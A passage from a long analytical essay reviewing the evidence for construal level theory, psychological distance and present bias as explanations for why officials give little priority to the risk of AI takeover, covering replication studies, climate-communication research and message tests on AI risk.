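Psychologists most often measure construal level with the Behavior Identification Form, which Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989 to study differences between people. It lists 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock", which describes how a person does it and counts as concrete, and "securing the house", which describes why and counts as abstract. The score is the number of abstract choices.

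The form therefore measures a fairly narrow kind of abstraction, a preference for purposes over methods. It doesn't measure vagueness, which is a large part of what people mean when they call takeover "abstract". An official who says "we must keep humans in charge of AI" would score as abstract, and one who says "developers must report incidents to the state" would score as concrete. This distinction is close to one sign of concreteness in official texts, which is whether they specify who must do what.

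Liberman and Trope used the form in 1998, in the experiment that began the research. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues later repeated the experiment in 78 laboratories, and they describe the original in detail in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025). The 32 participants imagined doing 19 of the activities, either tomorrow or next year. Liberman and Trope had dropped the other six, including voting, as a poor fit for their participants. People who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, with an effect size of *d* = 0.92. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a random person from the "next year" group would score as more abstract than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if distance made no difference.

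With so few participants, the estimate was very uncertain: its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.18, a small effect, to 1.66, a very large one. But other experiments soon found effects in the same direction. In 2006 Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to an apartment just outside the city or just outside Los Angeles, and those who imagined the Los Angeles apartment described their activities there more abstractly (*d* = 0.55). Liberman, Sagristano and Trope found in *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal* that people sorted objects into broader categories when the objects belonged to a situation in the distant future. People also expected good and bad experiences to be more extreme if those experiences were further in the future.

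### Why abstraction does not by itself predict neglect

If distance brings out the central features of an option, as the theory holds, then people should judge distant options mainly by those features. Liberman and Trope counted an option's desirability, or how good the result would be, as central, and its feasibility, or how easy the result is to get, as secondary. For example, someone deciding in January whether to take an evening class in September will think about learning Italian, but by September she will think about practical matters such as taking the bus to class.

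Soderberg and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Todorov, Goren and Trope tested this using likelihood as the form of distance. Participants rated how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns that were either very likely or very unlikely to go ahead, and whose content was either especially desirable or especially feasible for them. Lower likelihood made people more willing to sign up for the desirable campaigns and less willing to sign up for the feasible ones. By the same reasoning, people's values should influence their plans for next year more than their plans for tomorrow.

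For a danger like takeover, the theory therefore predicts almost the opposite of neglect. If the minister thinks about takeover abstractly, the theory predicts that she will give most weight to the stakes, whether people go on governing themselves, and less to the awkwardness of inspecting data centres. It also predicts that she will be more willing to back an ambitious treaty against a distant danger than against a near one. Claim 4, that officials give less urgency and support to what they think of abstractly, does not follow from claim 3 and needs its own evidence.

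The theory could explain neglect because a harm and its remedy can lie at different distances. A takeover may be decades off while a bill to prevent it is in committee next month, with a cost estimate and objections from industry. A minister would then judge the aim by her values and the bill by its practicality, so she might endorse the aim and vote against the bill. In that case officials would write more statements than prohibitions about loss of control, as they have done. But they would also do so if they didn't know which prohibition would prevent a takeover.

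Research has not settled whether thinking abstractly makes people's moral judgements more or less extreme. Eyal, Liberman and Trope found in 2008 that people judged virtuous and wicked acts more extremely when the acts were distant. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found in four experiments that people judged more extremely when prompted to think concretely. Žeželj and Jokić later ran a set of replications, which Calderon and colleagues list among those with mixed results. An official who thinks abstractly about a catastrophe might therefore be more appalled by it or less.

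### "Near" and "far" thinking about future technology

The economist Robin Hanson applied the theory to arguments about the future on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He calls concrete thought "near mode" and abstract thought "far mode", and allows for mixtures of the two. *near far thinking*, an Alignment Forum page that links to his posts, lists what tends to come to mind together in each mode. Near thinking goes with here, now and us, details, and safe, feasible acts. Far thinking goes with there, then and them, unlikely global events, confident predictions and polarised evaluations, and AI takeover fits nearly all of these.

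Hanson does not conclude that people neglect such events. According to a summary of his views by the research group AI Impacts, he thinks people are consistently overconfident in their estimates about abstract, distant things, including how long AI will take to reach human level. He also thinks that far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future focus on AI risk. So Hanson attributes overconfidence about distant technology to abstract thought, while in the explanation in seven claims, abstract thought causes officials' lack of concern.

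These views are compatible if abstraction makes some people too certain of a catastrophe and others too certain that there won't be one. In that case, we could not tell whether an official worries about takeover just from knowing that she thinks about it abstractly. Hanson writes that people in far mode are less selfish and more concerned with others, which agrees with the theory's prediction about values, and he takes this as a reason to encourage far mode. His lists are generalisations from psychologists' experiments, so they are only as reliable as those experiments.

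### What the published studies add up to

Claim 3 looked well supported when Soderberg and colleagues combined the experiments that measured abstraction directly. Across 125 studies with 310 effects, the average effect was 0.475 (confidence interval 0.405 to 0.545) on a scale almost identical to *d*. Laboratories with no connection to Trope and Liberman found effects as large as theirs, and effects did not differ significantly across the four kinds of distance.

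The main doubt was that the published studies might exaggerate the effect, because journals prefer positive results and small experiments that find nothing often go unpublished. Soderberg and colleagues tried to correct for this with trim-and-fill, a method that plots each study's effect against its precision. In an unbiased literature, the imprecise studies scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If one side has gaps, the method fills them with invented mirror images of studies on the other side and recalculates the average. It added 39 studies, and the estimate fell to 0.299. The correction may be too large, because real differences between experiments can also make the plot lopsided.

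A later correction went much further and put the effect of distance on abstraction near zero. In a preprint that Calderon and colleagues summarise, Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data with robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over many models of publication bias, including some that assume no effect. They also found far more positive results than studies with such low statistical power should have produced.

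Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this method's averaging can pull an estimate towards zero twice, once through its assumption about how large a real effect is likely to be and again through the weight it gives to models with no effect. If so, a result near zero would not show that the effect is absent. With statistical corrections, researchers can only guess what unpublished studies found, so large new studies provide better evidence if their results are published whatever the outcome.

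In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood tested whether people think more abstractly about the distant future. Ledgerwood had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, and the three now thought it had probably overestimated the effect. They registered their analysis plan in advance and recruited 520 students at the University of California, Davis. Each student picked the correct date one day or one year ahead, spent a minute imagining life on that date, and then filled in the Behavior Identification Form. The researchers excluded students who got the date wrong or failed other checks, which left 485.

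Students who had imagined the following year made an average of 13.88 abstract choices out of 25, against 12.60 for those who had imagined the following day. The effect size was 0.28, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.46. A randomly chosen student from the next-year group would score as more abstract than one from the next-day group about 58 per cent of the time. The effect varied considerably between activities, as these five examples show.

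| Activity | Concrete description | Abstract description | Chose abstract, one day ahead | Chose abstract, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Following lines of print | Gaining knowledge | 63% | 79% |
| Filling out a personality test | Answering questions | Revealing what you're like | 48% | 62% |
| Locking a door | Putting a key in the lock | Securing the house | 65% | 70% |
| Voting | Marking a ballot | Influencing the election | 51% | 50% |
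| Picking an apple | Pulling an apple off a branch | Getting something to eat | 78% | 69% |

The figures for single activities are noisy, and Sánchez and colleagues warn against using them to choose the most sensitive activities. Still, voting, the only political act on the form, hardly changed, which is a slight problem for an explanation of political behaviour. The researchers also list an unpublished 2009 experiment by Bar-Anan, with 897 participants, in which people thinking of the more distant future gave *less* abstract answers. The largest of the other experiments they list had 150 participants.

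### Whether improbable events seem more abstract

Takeover differs from misuse most clearly in likelihood, and the evidence that unlikely events seem more abstract has always been thin. In the 2015 meta-analysis, only eight of the 310 effects concerned likelihood, and seven of those came from a single 2006 paper by Wakslak, Trope, Liberman and Alony. Its seven experiments each had between 20 and 95 participants. In most of the experiments, the researchers told participants that they had either a 5 or a 95 per cent chance of doing some task.

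Several of the researchers who later ran the 78-laboratory study had repeated two of these experiments in Sweden. In *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2020), 115 people watched a video of a woman folding papers and drawing shapes on them, and were told that they were either very likely or very unlikely to do the task themselves afterwards. They pressed a key whenever one meaningful action seemed to end and another begin. If people think of unlikely tasks abstractly, those told it was unlikely should have divided the video into fewer, larger pieces. They divided it into slightly more pieces, 6.8 on average against 6.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The original experiment had found an effect of 1.54 with 20 participants.

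The other replication used pictures that are hard to recognise because parts are missing or hidden under a snow-like pattern. Identifying them means abstracting the whole from fragments, so construal level theory predicts that people will do better on a test they think they are unlikely to take for real. Among 120 participants, performance did not depend on likelihood, though their answers showed they had understood which test was the likely one. In both experiments, the data were around ten times more probable if likelihood had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

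The original film had been lost, so the video experiment used a replacement. The Swedish participants divided it into far fewer pieces than the Americans had used for the original. Despite these differences, when the researchers combined their results with the older ones, studies with larger samples found smaller effects, which usually means that the small studies had exaggerated the effect. The researchers advised psychologists not to treat likelihood as a psychological distance until it had been tested further.

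### The study in 78 laboratories

The same group then organised a much larger test, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* in 2026. Reviewers assessed the plan before the data came in, so the result could not affect whether the journal accepted the study. Laboratories in 27 countries and regions contributed 11,775 participants. Each took part in one of four experiments, on time, space, social relation or likelihood, and all four used the Behavior Identification Form.

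To test distance in time and space, the researchers repeated the experiments by Liberman and Trope and by Fujita and colleagues, using materials the original researchers supplied. No earlier experiment on social relation or likelihood met their criteria, so they adapted the same designs for those. In the table, a positive effect means that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

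| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Original effect (*d*) | New effect (*d*) and 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Activities tomorrow | Activities next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | New home just outside one's own city | New home near a far-off city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social relation | Someone similar in age, gender and interests | Someone different in all of them | None suitable | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
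| Likelihood | Helping a friend move, 95% chance | Helping a friend move, 5% chance | None suitable | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

The effect of time was in the predicted direction but about a twelfth of its original size. People who imagined next year chose, on average, about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one imagining next year would be the more abstract thinker about 52 per cent of the time. An experiment would need almost 5,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small, but the median earlier experiment had 70.

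In the test of social relation, people described a similar person's actions more abstractly than a different person's, which seemed to contradict the theory. The cause was a flaw in the form, whose abstract descriptions are mostly more flattering than its concrete ones. For "resisting temptation", for example, the abstract choice is "showing moral courage" and the concrete one is "saying no". Participants apparently gave the kinder description to the person who resembled them. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive each description sounded, the effect disappeared (*d* = 0.006). The same control raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, and left the effects of space and likelihood at 0.03.

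The results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce, and neither country nor language made a detectable difference, so there was no sign that the weak average masked a strong effect in some places. Distance had little effect even though the form was sensitive enough to detect abstract thinking. In an earlier test, scores on the form moved by 1.42 standard deviations when the researchers told people outright to think abstractly or concretely. It was the only one of the five measures they tried that worked as intended on a computer.

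Calderon and colleagues repeated two famous experiments, which might have been unusually weak. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at the Budapest conference of SIPS, a society that works to improve psychological research, avoids that problem by testing 20 published studies picked at random. The auditors repeated each study with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, 6,513 in all, and 19 of the 20 failed to replicate. The average effect was below a correlation of 0.10, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2. A conference presentation deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed paper, but the random selection makes this a fairer sample of the literature than any pair of famous experiments.

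### The defence of the theory

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary also published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, defends the theory with criticisms of the 78-laboratory study and new evidence for an effect of time. According to the commentary, many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they answered in, and some translations lost the intended meaning. It also describes the manipulations of distance as confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the descriptions sounded, and objects that the checks on these manipulations did not test the versions participants had seen.

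The complaint about inattention has some merit. About 17 per cent of participants couldn't say afterwards what distance they had been asked to imagine. When Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, though the confidence interval then just included zero. But one multiple-choice question is a crude test of attention. Sánchez and colleagues had students choose a date and think about it for a minute, and found an effect more than three times as large. The two confidence intervals overlap, so some of that difference could be chance, but thinking carefully about the date probably matters.

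The objections about language fit the data less well. If poor translation had hidden a real effect, the effect should have been larger in some languages than in others, but the researchers found no such difference across 15 languages. The complaint that the manipulations were weak also applies to the original study of time, which used essentially the same instruction to imagine activities "tomorrow" or "next year" and supposedly produced an effect of 0.92 in 32 people.

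The objection about the checks is partly right. To avoid relying on memory, Calderon and colleagues asked participants from one experiment to rate the near or distant version used in another. Those raters judged next year to be farther away than tomorrow, and a 5 per cent chance to be far less likely than a 95 per cent one. Their ratings don't show that next year still felt far away to participants while they were choosing descriptions of toothbrushing.

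The commentary reanalyzes some of the multilab data and reports a new replication, and both show an effect of time on construal level. It also cites other recent studies that registered their plans in advance and had adequate samples. The preprint *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* likewise found that distance in time affected how abstract people's language was, after changing the design so that each participant thought about both near and distant events. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise from differences between people, but participants who see both versions may guess the purpose of the experiment.

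Calderon and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the commentary by October 2026, though some of their original analyses, such as the comparison between languages, already bear on its objections. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions design and measurement, but it is mainly about how psychologists should revise a theory as evidence accumulates, and it doesn't declare this one a success or a failure.

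### How far claim 3 applies to takeover and to officials

The defence of the theory is strongest for distance in time. Sánchez and colleagues, the preprint and the new replication all find that people think somewhat more abstractly about later events, and even the multilab study found a trace of this. The effect is probably real but small. It might be larger over the intervals that matter for AI. The multilab study compared tomorrow with next year, whereas many people who expect an AI takeover place it decades ahead. Soderberg and colleagues found that the size of the gap in time affected the results, but none of the large replications used a gap of decades.

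The replications found no effect of likelihood, which is the more serious problem for claim 3. But the experiments made events improbable without making them unfamiliar. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of helping a friend move house still knows what moving house is like, whereas nobody knows what an AI takeover is like. Only one of the likelihood studies in the 2015 meta-analysis compared true events with false or hypothetical ones, so the kind of distance that best separates takeover from misuse is nearly untested.

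This again raises the possibility that officials think abstractly about takeover because they lack details, not because it is far away. Because they were paid to, Cold War planners could work out food stocks and bunker staffing for a nuclear war that never came. If distance were the cause, a minister would think more concretely about takeover once she believed it was near. If she only lacked details, a thorough briefing would be enough, even if she still thought takeover remote and unlikely. The weak replications favour the lack of details as the explanation, but only indirectly, since none of them compared the effects of distance and knowledge.

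None of these studies recruited officials. The average participant in the multilab study was 21.6 years old, more than two-thirds were women, and most laboratories gave course credit for taking part. The results hardly varied across 27 countries and regions, which is some reason to expect them to hold for other adults. But civil servants who draft regulations work mostly on methods and procedures, which may lead them to think more concretely than students about everything, including remote dangers. Elected politicians who speak in slogans might think more abstractly about everything, including fraud.

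Trope and Liberman also hold the reverse, that thinking about something abstractly makes it feel farther away. The multilab study did not test this, because it changed only the distance and measured abstraction. If it is true, a loose phrase such as "loss of control" could make a takeover feel remote, and a clearer definition would make it feel closer. However, 19 failures in 20 randomly chosen studies are a reason to be wary of the theory's other predictions, at least until someone tests this one with a few thousand people.

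## From feeling close to supporting action

Claim 4, that officials give less urgency and less support to harms they think of abstractly, could be true even if distance does little to make people think abstractly. Few researchers have tested exactly this claim. Most have asked whether people do more about a risk that feels closer, and many have not distinguished between feeling that a risk is close, worrying about it, and supporting a costly measure against it.

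A transport minister who commutes by ferry is close to the risk of a sinking in every sense. She may never worry about it and still vote to pay for more lifeboats because an inspector recommended them. Her neighbour may lie awake worrying about a war between great powers, yet oppose any tax rise to pay for defence.

An official who backs a measure also gives up money, parliamentary time or the goodwill of an industry, whereas anyone can say in a survey that a risk feels close or worries them. About ten times as many British lawmakers endorsed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence as backed the amendment on AI emergency powers, though the amendment was newer and only MPs could sign it in the Commons.

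### Climate change as the longest test

Psychologists have studied the link between feeling close to a problem and acting on it mostly in relation to climate change. *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) describes an early British survey in which people who felt closer to climate change were more concerned and more willing to cut their energy use. But people who thought it would mainly hurt developing countries, a form of social distance, were also more willing to act.

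According to construal-level theory, closeness should change what people base a decision on, but should not in itself make them more willing to act. *“Proximising” Climate Change Reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) reports two experiments that tested this by leading some participants to think of climate change as near and others as distant. Participants with the near focus relied more on their fear when they judged the risk and decided whether to support action, while those with the distant focus relied more on their scepticism.

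If this is right, a campaign that makes a danger feel closer will mostly move people who already fear it. Someone who isn't afraid of floods would be no more likely to support a flood tax after hearing that her own street will flood. The evidence for this is mixed. The pattern appeared when Brügger and colleagues used participants' reported fear, but not when they tried to create fear. People who say they are afraid of climate change differ from others in many ways, including their politics, so something other than fear may have produced the pattern.

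Wang and colleagues measured closeness and abstraction separately, which earlier climate studies had not done. They surveyed 217 Australians in 2014 and another 216 in 2016, in samples that roughly matched the population. To measure distance, they asked how strongly people agreed with statements such as "Climate change will not change my life, or my family's lives anytime soon". To measure action, they asked how willing people were to give up time, money, effort and social relationships for the environment, and had them vote in an imaginary referendum on five emissions policies. The policies ranged from one that cost nothing and did nothing to one that cut emissions by 25 per cent and national income by $1,200 a person.

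In the first survey, people who felt closer to climate change were more willing to make personal sacrifices, even after adjusting for age, politics and scepticism. The referendum is the better parallel to an official's decision, and there closeness made no separate difference once the model included scepticism. In the second survey, closeness did not predict personal sacrifices in the full model either.

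One reason for these unstable results is that distance and scepticism were strongly correlated, at 0.79 in the first survey and 0.74 in the second, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Statistical models cannot reliably separate the effects of two measures that are so similar. It is similarly hard to tell whether a minister who calls AI takeover remote feels distant from it or doubts that it will happen.

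Reluctance to act might also make a risk feel distant. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who don't want to make sacrifices may mentally distance themselves from climate change. Similarly, a minister who has promised to cut regulation has a motive to find AI takeover far-fetched, so her policy might be the reason it feels distant to her.

The two surveys do not support the part of claim 4 about abstraction. In the first, abstract thinking was unrelated to distance on every measure. For the second, Wang and colleagues wrote environmental items for the Behavior Identification Form, such as whether carpooling is "sharing transportation with others" or "reducing the number of cars on the road". People who chose the abstract descriptions felt *closer* to climate change and were more willing to make sacrifices. The wording may explain this, because the abstract descriptions name environmental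 goals and committed environmentalists are likely to pick them. But the same overlap exists in AI policy, where "keeping humans in control" is both the abstract description of a safety rule and the reason to want it.

Surveys cannot show whether closeness changes behaviour, so Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 319 students in Perth in 2015. Most of them watched a video map of rainfall declining over south-western Australia across seventy years. The researchers varied only the dates, so that severe drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085. Each student then received an envelope of ten one-dollar coins and could keep them or put any number into a charity's locked box. On the way out, they could choose Fairtrade or ordinary chocolate.

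Students gave about six dollars on average, and neither the date of the drought nor an exercise in concrete or abstract thinking made a reliable difference to the donations or the chocolate. But students who saw a drought set in 2085 felt no farther from climate change than those who saw one set in 2014, so the experiment could not show what effect feeling close has. Each group also had fewer than fifty people, which is too few to detect a small effect.

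Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026) combined the results of many such studies in a preregistered meta-analysis, *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* Across 40 correlational studies with 36,305 people, those who felt farther from climate change tended to do less about it. The correlation was −0.24, so distance accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in action. Across 34 experiments with 57,855 people, attempts to reduce distance had almost no effect on action (a correlation of 0.03). An earlier review by van Valkengoed and colleagues also concluded that people who see climate change as more distant do not necessarily do less about it.

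The gap between the surveys and the experiments has two possible explanations. People may feel close to climate change mostly because they care about the climate, in which case making them feel closer would change little. Or feeling close may matter, and the experiments were too weak to produce it, as in Perth. Langlais and colleagues give some support to the second explanation, since experiments that changed several dimensions of distance at once had larger effects than those that changed one. In an exploratory analysis, they found that effects on personal intentions could exceed a correlation of 0.10 in the best conditions, though people do not always act on their intentions.

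It is also unclear whether worry leads to action. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026), a meta-analysis of anxiety about the environment, calls the relationship "far from settled" and describes some earlier findings that suggest anxiety stops people from acting.

### The As-If Machine

To find out what closeness does, researchers need a method that reliably changes it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that helps a person write a story about her own life after some event. She first fills in a form about her circumstances, such as her work and routine. Language models use her answers to write the opening of the story and plan how the event would affect her. She then continues the story, and whenever she pauses, the program suggests a few words that she can accept or ignore.

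The first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, was about science funding. One group spent about six minutes using the AI program to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants that train specialists. A second group read a story that earlier researchers had used to build support for science, about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third group used the program to write about an unrelated topic, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. Comparison with this third group shows whether writing with an AI program is enough to change people's answers.

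The second experiment, run in August 2026 with 894 people, was about satellite security. Participants working with the machine wrote about a satellite cyberattack that disrupted their day, and the reading group read a scenario from a NATO workshop. Ashkinaze and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses for both experiments. The table gives the effect of writing the personalised story, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

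| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert-written story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Policy attitudes | Expert-written story | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

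The machine made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but its effect on attitudes was much less consistent. Support for satellite security rose substantially. Support for science funding rose only a little, and its gain over unrelated writing could be due to chance. So a method can make a risk feel much closer without much changing what people want the government to do.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference depends on how settled people's opinions already were. The news had covered science funding about thirty times as much as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of people's attitudes to it. The results for familiarity fit this explanation. Participants who knew more about science funding still felt closer to it after writing their story, by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but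 their attitudes did not change. The attitudes of those who knew little changed by 0.32. In the satellite experiment, even the more familiar group's attitudes changed by 0.47.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were. The two experiments also differed in their questions. The first asked participants how much American science had benefited them over the past decade and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. People who had used the machine said 19 per cent on average, against 17 per cent for readers of the expert's story. The true share is below 1 per cent, so the answers are weak evidence of support for any realistic budget. The second experiment used seven sliders on how important satellite security was, how much to spend on it and whether to vote against politicians who cut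 it.

The machine mostly changed personal relevance. In the satellite experiment, one of the four questions on closeness asked whether an attack felt abstract or concrete. On a scale from 1 to 9, people who had written their own story rated it 6.5, against 6.2 for readers of the expert's scenario. The gap was much wider, 7.9 against 7.0, on whether they could see effects on their daily lives. Claim 4 is about abstraction, the part of closeness that the personalised story improved least.

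Participants' comments in the satellite experiment suggest how readers might react to a story about AI takeover. Many learned from the story how much they relied on satellites to pay by card or find their way. A takeover story could probably show readers how much they rely on the AI systems that run payrolls and power grids. The most common complaint was that the story was implausible, with one participant calling it "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and a takeover is harder to believe than a satellite attack. Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, which would be a problem for anyone trying to interest a legislator in inspection rules.

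The experiments measured the opinions of volunteers from an online panel immediately after the task. Participants could move a slider towards more spending at no expense to themselves and without saying which other programme should lose the money. The experiments did not directly measure worry, so the results link closeness to stated support but do not show whether people supported more spending because they were more worried.

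### Why the mediation analysis does not prove that closeness was the cause

Ashkinaze and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the machine's effect on attitudes came through closeness. In the science experiment, the machine raised closeness by 0.80 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing. Among people who had done the same task, each extra standard deviation of closeness went with about 0.41 more support. Multiplying the two numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.33, the support that closeness supposedly added.

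Only the 0.80 is an experimental result, since participants were randomly assigned to use the machine or not, while the 0.41 is a correlation between closeness and support. A woman whose sister is a cancer researcher will probably feel close to science funding and support it, whichever task she gets. Participants answered the questions on closeness and policy in one sitting, so some may have reported closeness because they already supported the policy. The machine may also have changed both answers separately, for instance by teaching people that card payments depend on satellites.

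The researchers calculated that, to remove the indirect effect, such a hidden influence would have to create a correlation of about 0.40 between the unexplained parts of closeness and support in the science experiment, and of 0.56 to 0.62 in the satellite experiment. These are high thresholds, but influences that strong do exist. In Wang and colleagues' first survey, scepticism had a correlation of 0.79 with distance and −0.64 with support for stronger climate policy.

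The science results also give reason for caution, because the machine's total effect on support, compared with unrelated writing, was only 0.10. If closeness added 0.33, something else must have taken away 0.23. The story may have put some people off, since several refused to believe in a 14-month wait. Or the 0.41 may be too high because it includes the views people already held. In that case the 0.33 includes support that closeness did not create, and the negative effect offsets the excess.

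The satellite experiment is better evidence that closeness matters, because it found a large total effect without needing such a subtraction. Still, it shows for certain only that the personal details, plot and writing together changed opinions.

### Messages about AI

Neither of those experiments was about AI as a danger. The closest test of messages about AI risk is in *From catastrophic to concrete*, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling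 of four messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The study concludes that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate in their lives.

The ranking only partly fits that conclusion. Weapons of mass destruction ranked above inequality and mental health, although no one has yet been harmed by an AI-made weapon of that kind and chatbots already affect people's mental health. Officials similarly treat an AI-assisted pandemic as a concrete problem. Wording also mattered. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, so the three messages about extinction are a small sample of what one could say about it.

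The method forces people to choose between messages, so it measures only which they prefer. An existential message could persuade someone to sign a petition and still lose every time to one about jobs. The test also didn't ask how close or how worrying each danger felt, so it cannot show that distance caused the low score. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for the psychological causes it proposes. One of these is that reminders of death make people defensive, which would reduce support for action against extinction even if extinction felt very close.

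The co-authors are campaigners with an interest in the result, but their finding that early warnings of mortal danger fail with most of the public goes against their own experience. In a footnote, they count themselves among the people whom such warnings moved to action. They plan to win support through everyday harms, then use it to push for general measures, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that the campaign might instead end with age limits on chatbots.

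Their other research shows that people can worry about a problem without supporting action on it. In polls, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet people rank AI low among the problems facing society. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a political issue, and thought retraining was their own responsibility. So although jobs were the theme that did best in the message test, many people did not expect the government to solve the problem.

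The co-authors also address a possible counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although no one had lived through such a war. They reply that schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people remembered bombed cities. People imagining an AI takeover can draw only on films such as *The Terminator*. Climate campaigners have a similar problem with the photograph of a lone polar bear on shrinking ice. According to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the image makes the crisis seem to be happening far away, to animals most of us have never met.

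A smaller study tested whether a story about one victim raises more concern than statistics do. Tabi Ward ran it for her honours thesis, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each of 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read one short text about a risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. Half the texts followed one person who was harmed, and the others gave the scale of the problem in numbers.

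All the stories raised concern, and those with a single victim raised it slightly more. The difference was statistically significant, but that level of significance in a sample this large implies an effect of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, since readers rated the single-victim stories as more vivid. A caption in the post gives the opposite result, probably by mistake, as the numbers agree with the text. The vividness explanation relies on a mediation analysis with the same weakness as the one for the As-If Machine.

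The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, and it was the only one that did not come from a news report. So a harm that hasn't happened can move people as much as one that has, if they can picture someone suffering it. That is encouraging for anyone trying to make takeover vivid, but the story was still about misuse, with a familiar kind of weapon and an obvious victim. The study also measured concern and did not ask about any policy.

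### What follows for officials

All of these participants were students or members of the public. The closest evidence on officials comes from Hatz and colleagues, who gave some American local officials a prompt about local children. The prompt had no clear effect on their views of AI, but it was only a few sentences long, and the climate experiments suggest that light interventions seldom change anything.

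A personalised exercise would probably make takeover feel closer to an official, as it did for two different risks among the public. Whether she would then support a costly measure might depend on how settled her opinions are. A township supervisor who has never thought about loss of control resembles the satellite participants, and might change her views a lot. A minister who has already defended her government's position on AI in public is more like people who know about science funding, who felt closer but did not change their minds. If so, feeling closer would have the least effect on the views of officials with the most power over AI policy.

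Officials also have reasons for their decisions that survey participants lack. A treasury official may worry about takeover and still reject a bill because she thinks the proposed inspections won't work. A legislator who feels no closeness to the risk may back the same bill because her voters want it or the security services asked for it. Many officials routinely spend money on dangers they will never face, such as floods in districts they have never visited, so personal closeness may matter less to them than to the public, though no one has tested this.

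Even if making AI takeover feel closer increased officials' support for action, that would not prove that psychological distance had caused their neglect. A legislator might write a story about a takeover in her own town and then vote for emergency powers, but a plain briefing of the same length might have led her to vote the same way.

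## Present bias: why prevention is put off

An official can feel close to a danger, support a measure against it, and still never get round to adopting the measure. Claim 5 is that present bias causes this. Economists have a short formula for present bias, which can be used to work out how much of officials' attitude to AI the bias could explain.

### Steady discounting and the extra weight on now

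Most people would rather have something good this year than next year. The standard model of this impatience multiplies a benefit by a discount factor, δ (delta), for every year of waiting. If δ is 0.97, an official counts a benefit next year at 97 per cent of its value and one in two years at 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94 per cent. She values a whole plan at

*U* = *u*₀ + δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …

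where *u*₀ is the utility (benefit minus cost) she gets now, *u*₁ is the utility a year from now, and so on. This is exponential discounting, in which the weight shrinks by the same proportion every year. It makes people consistent. An official who would pay £10 million in 2030 to prevent £13 million of harm in 2031 will still want to when 2030 arrives, unless she has learned something new, because only the gap between the two dates matters.

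Real people often change their minds without learning anything new. Someone may take $100 today over $110 next week, yet prefer $110 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52. Economists call this reversal present bias, and the usual formula for it adds one number, β (beta):

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

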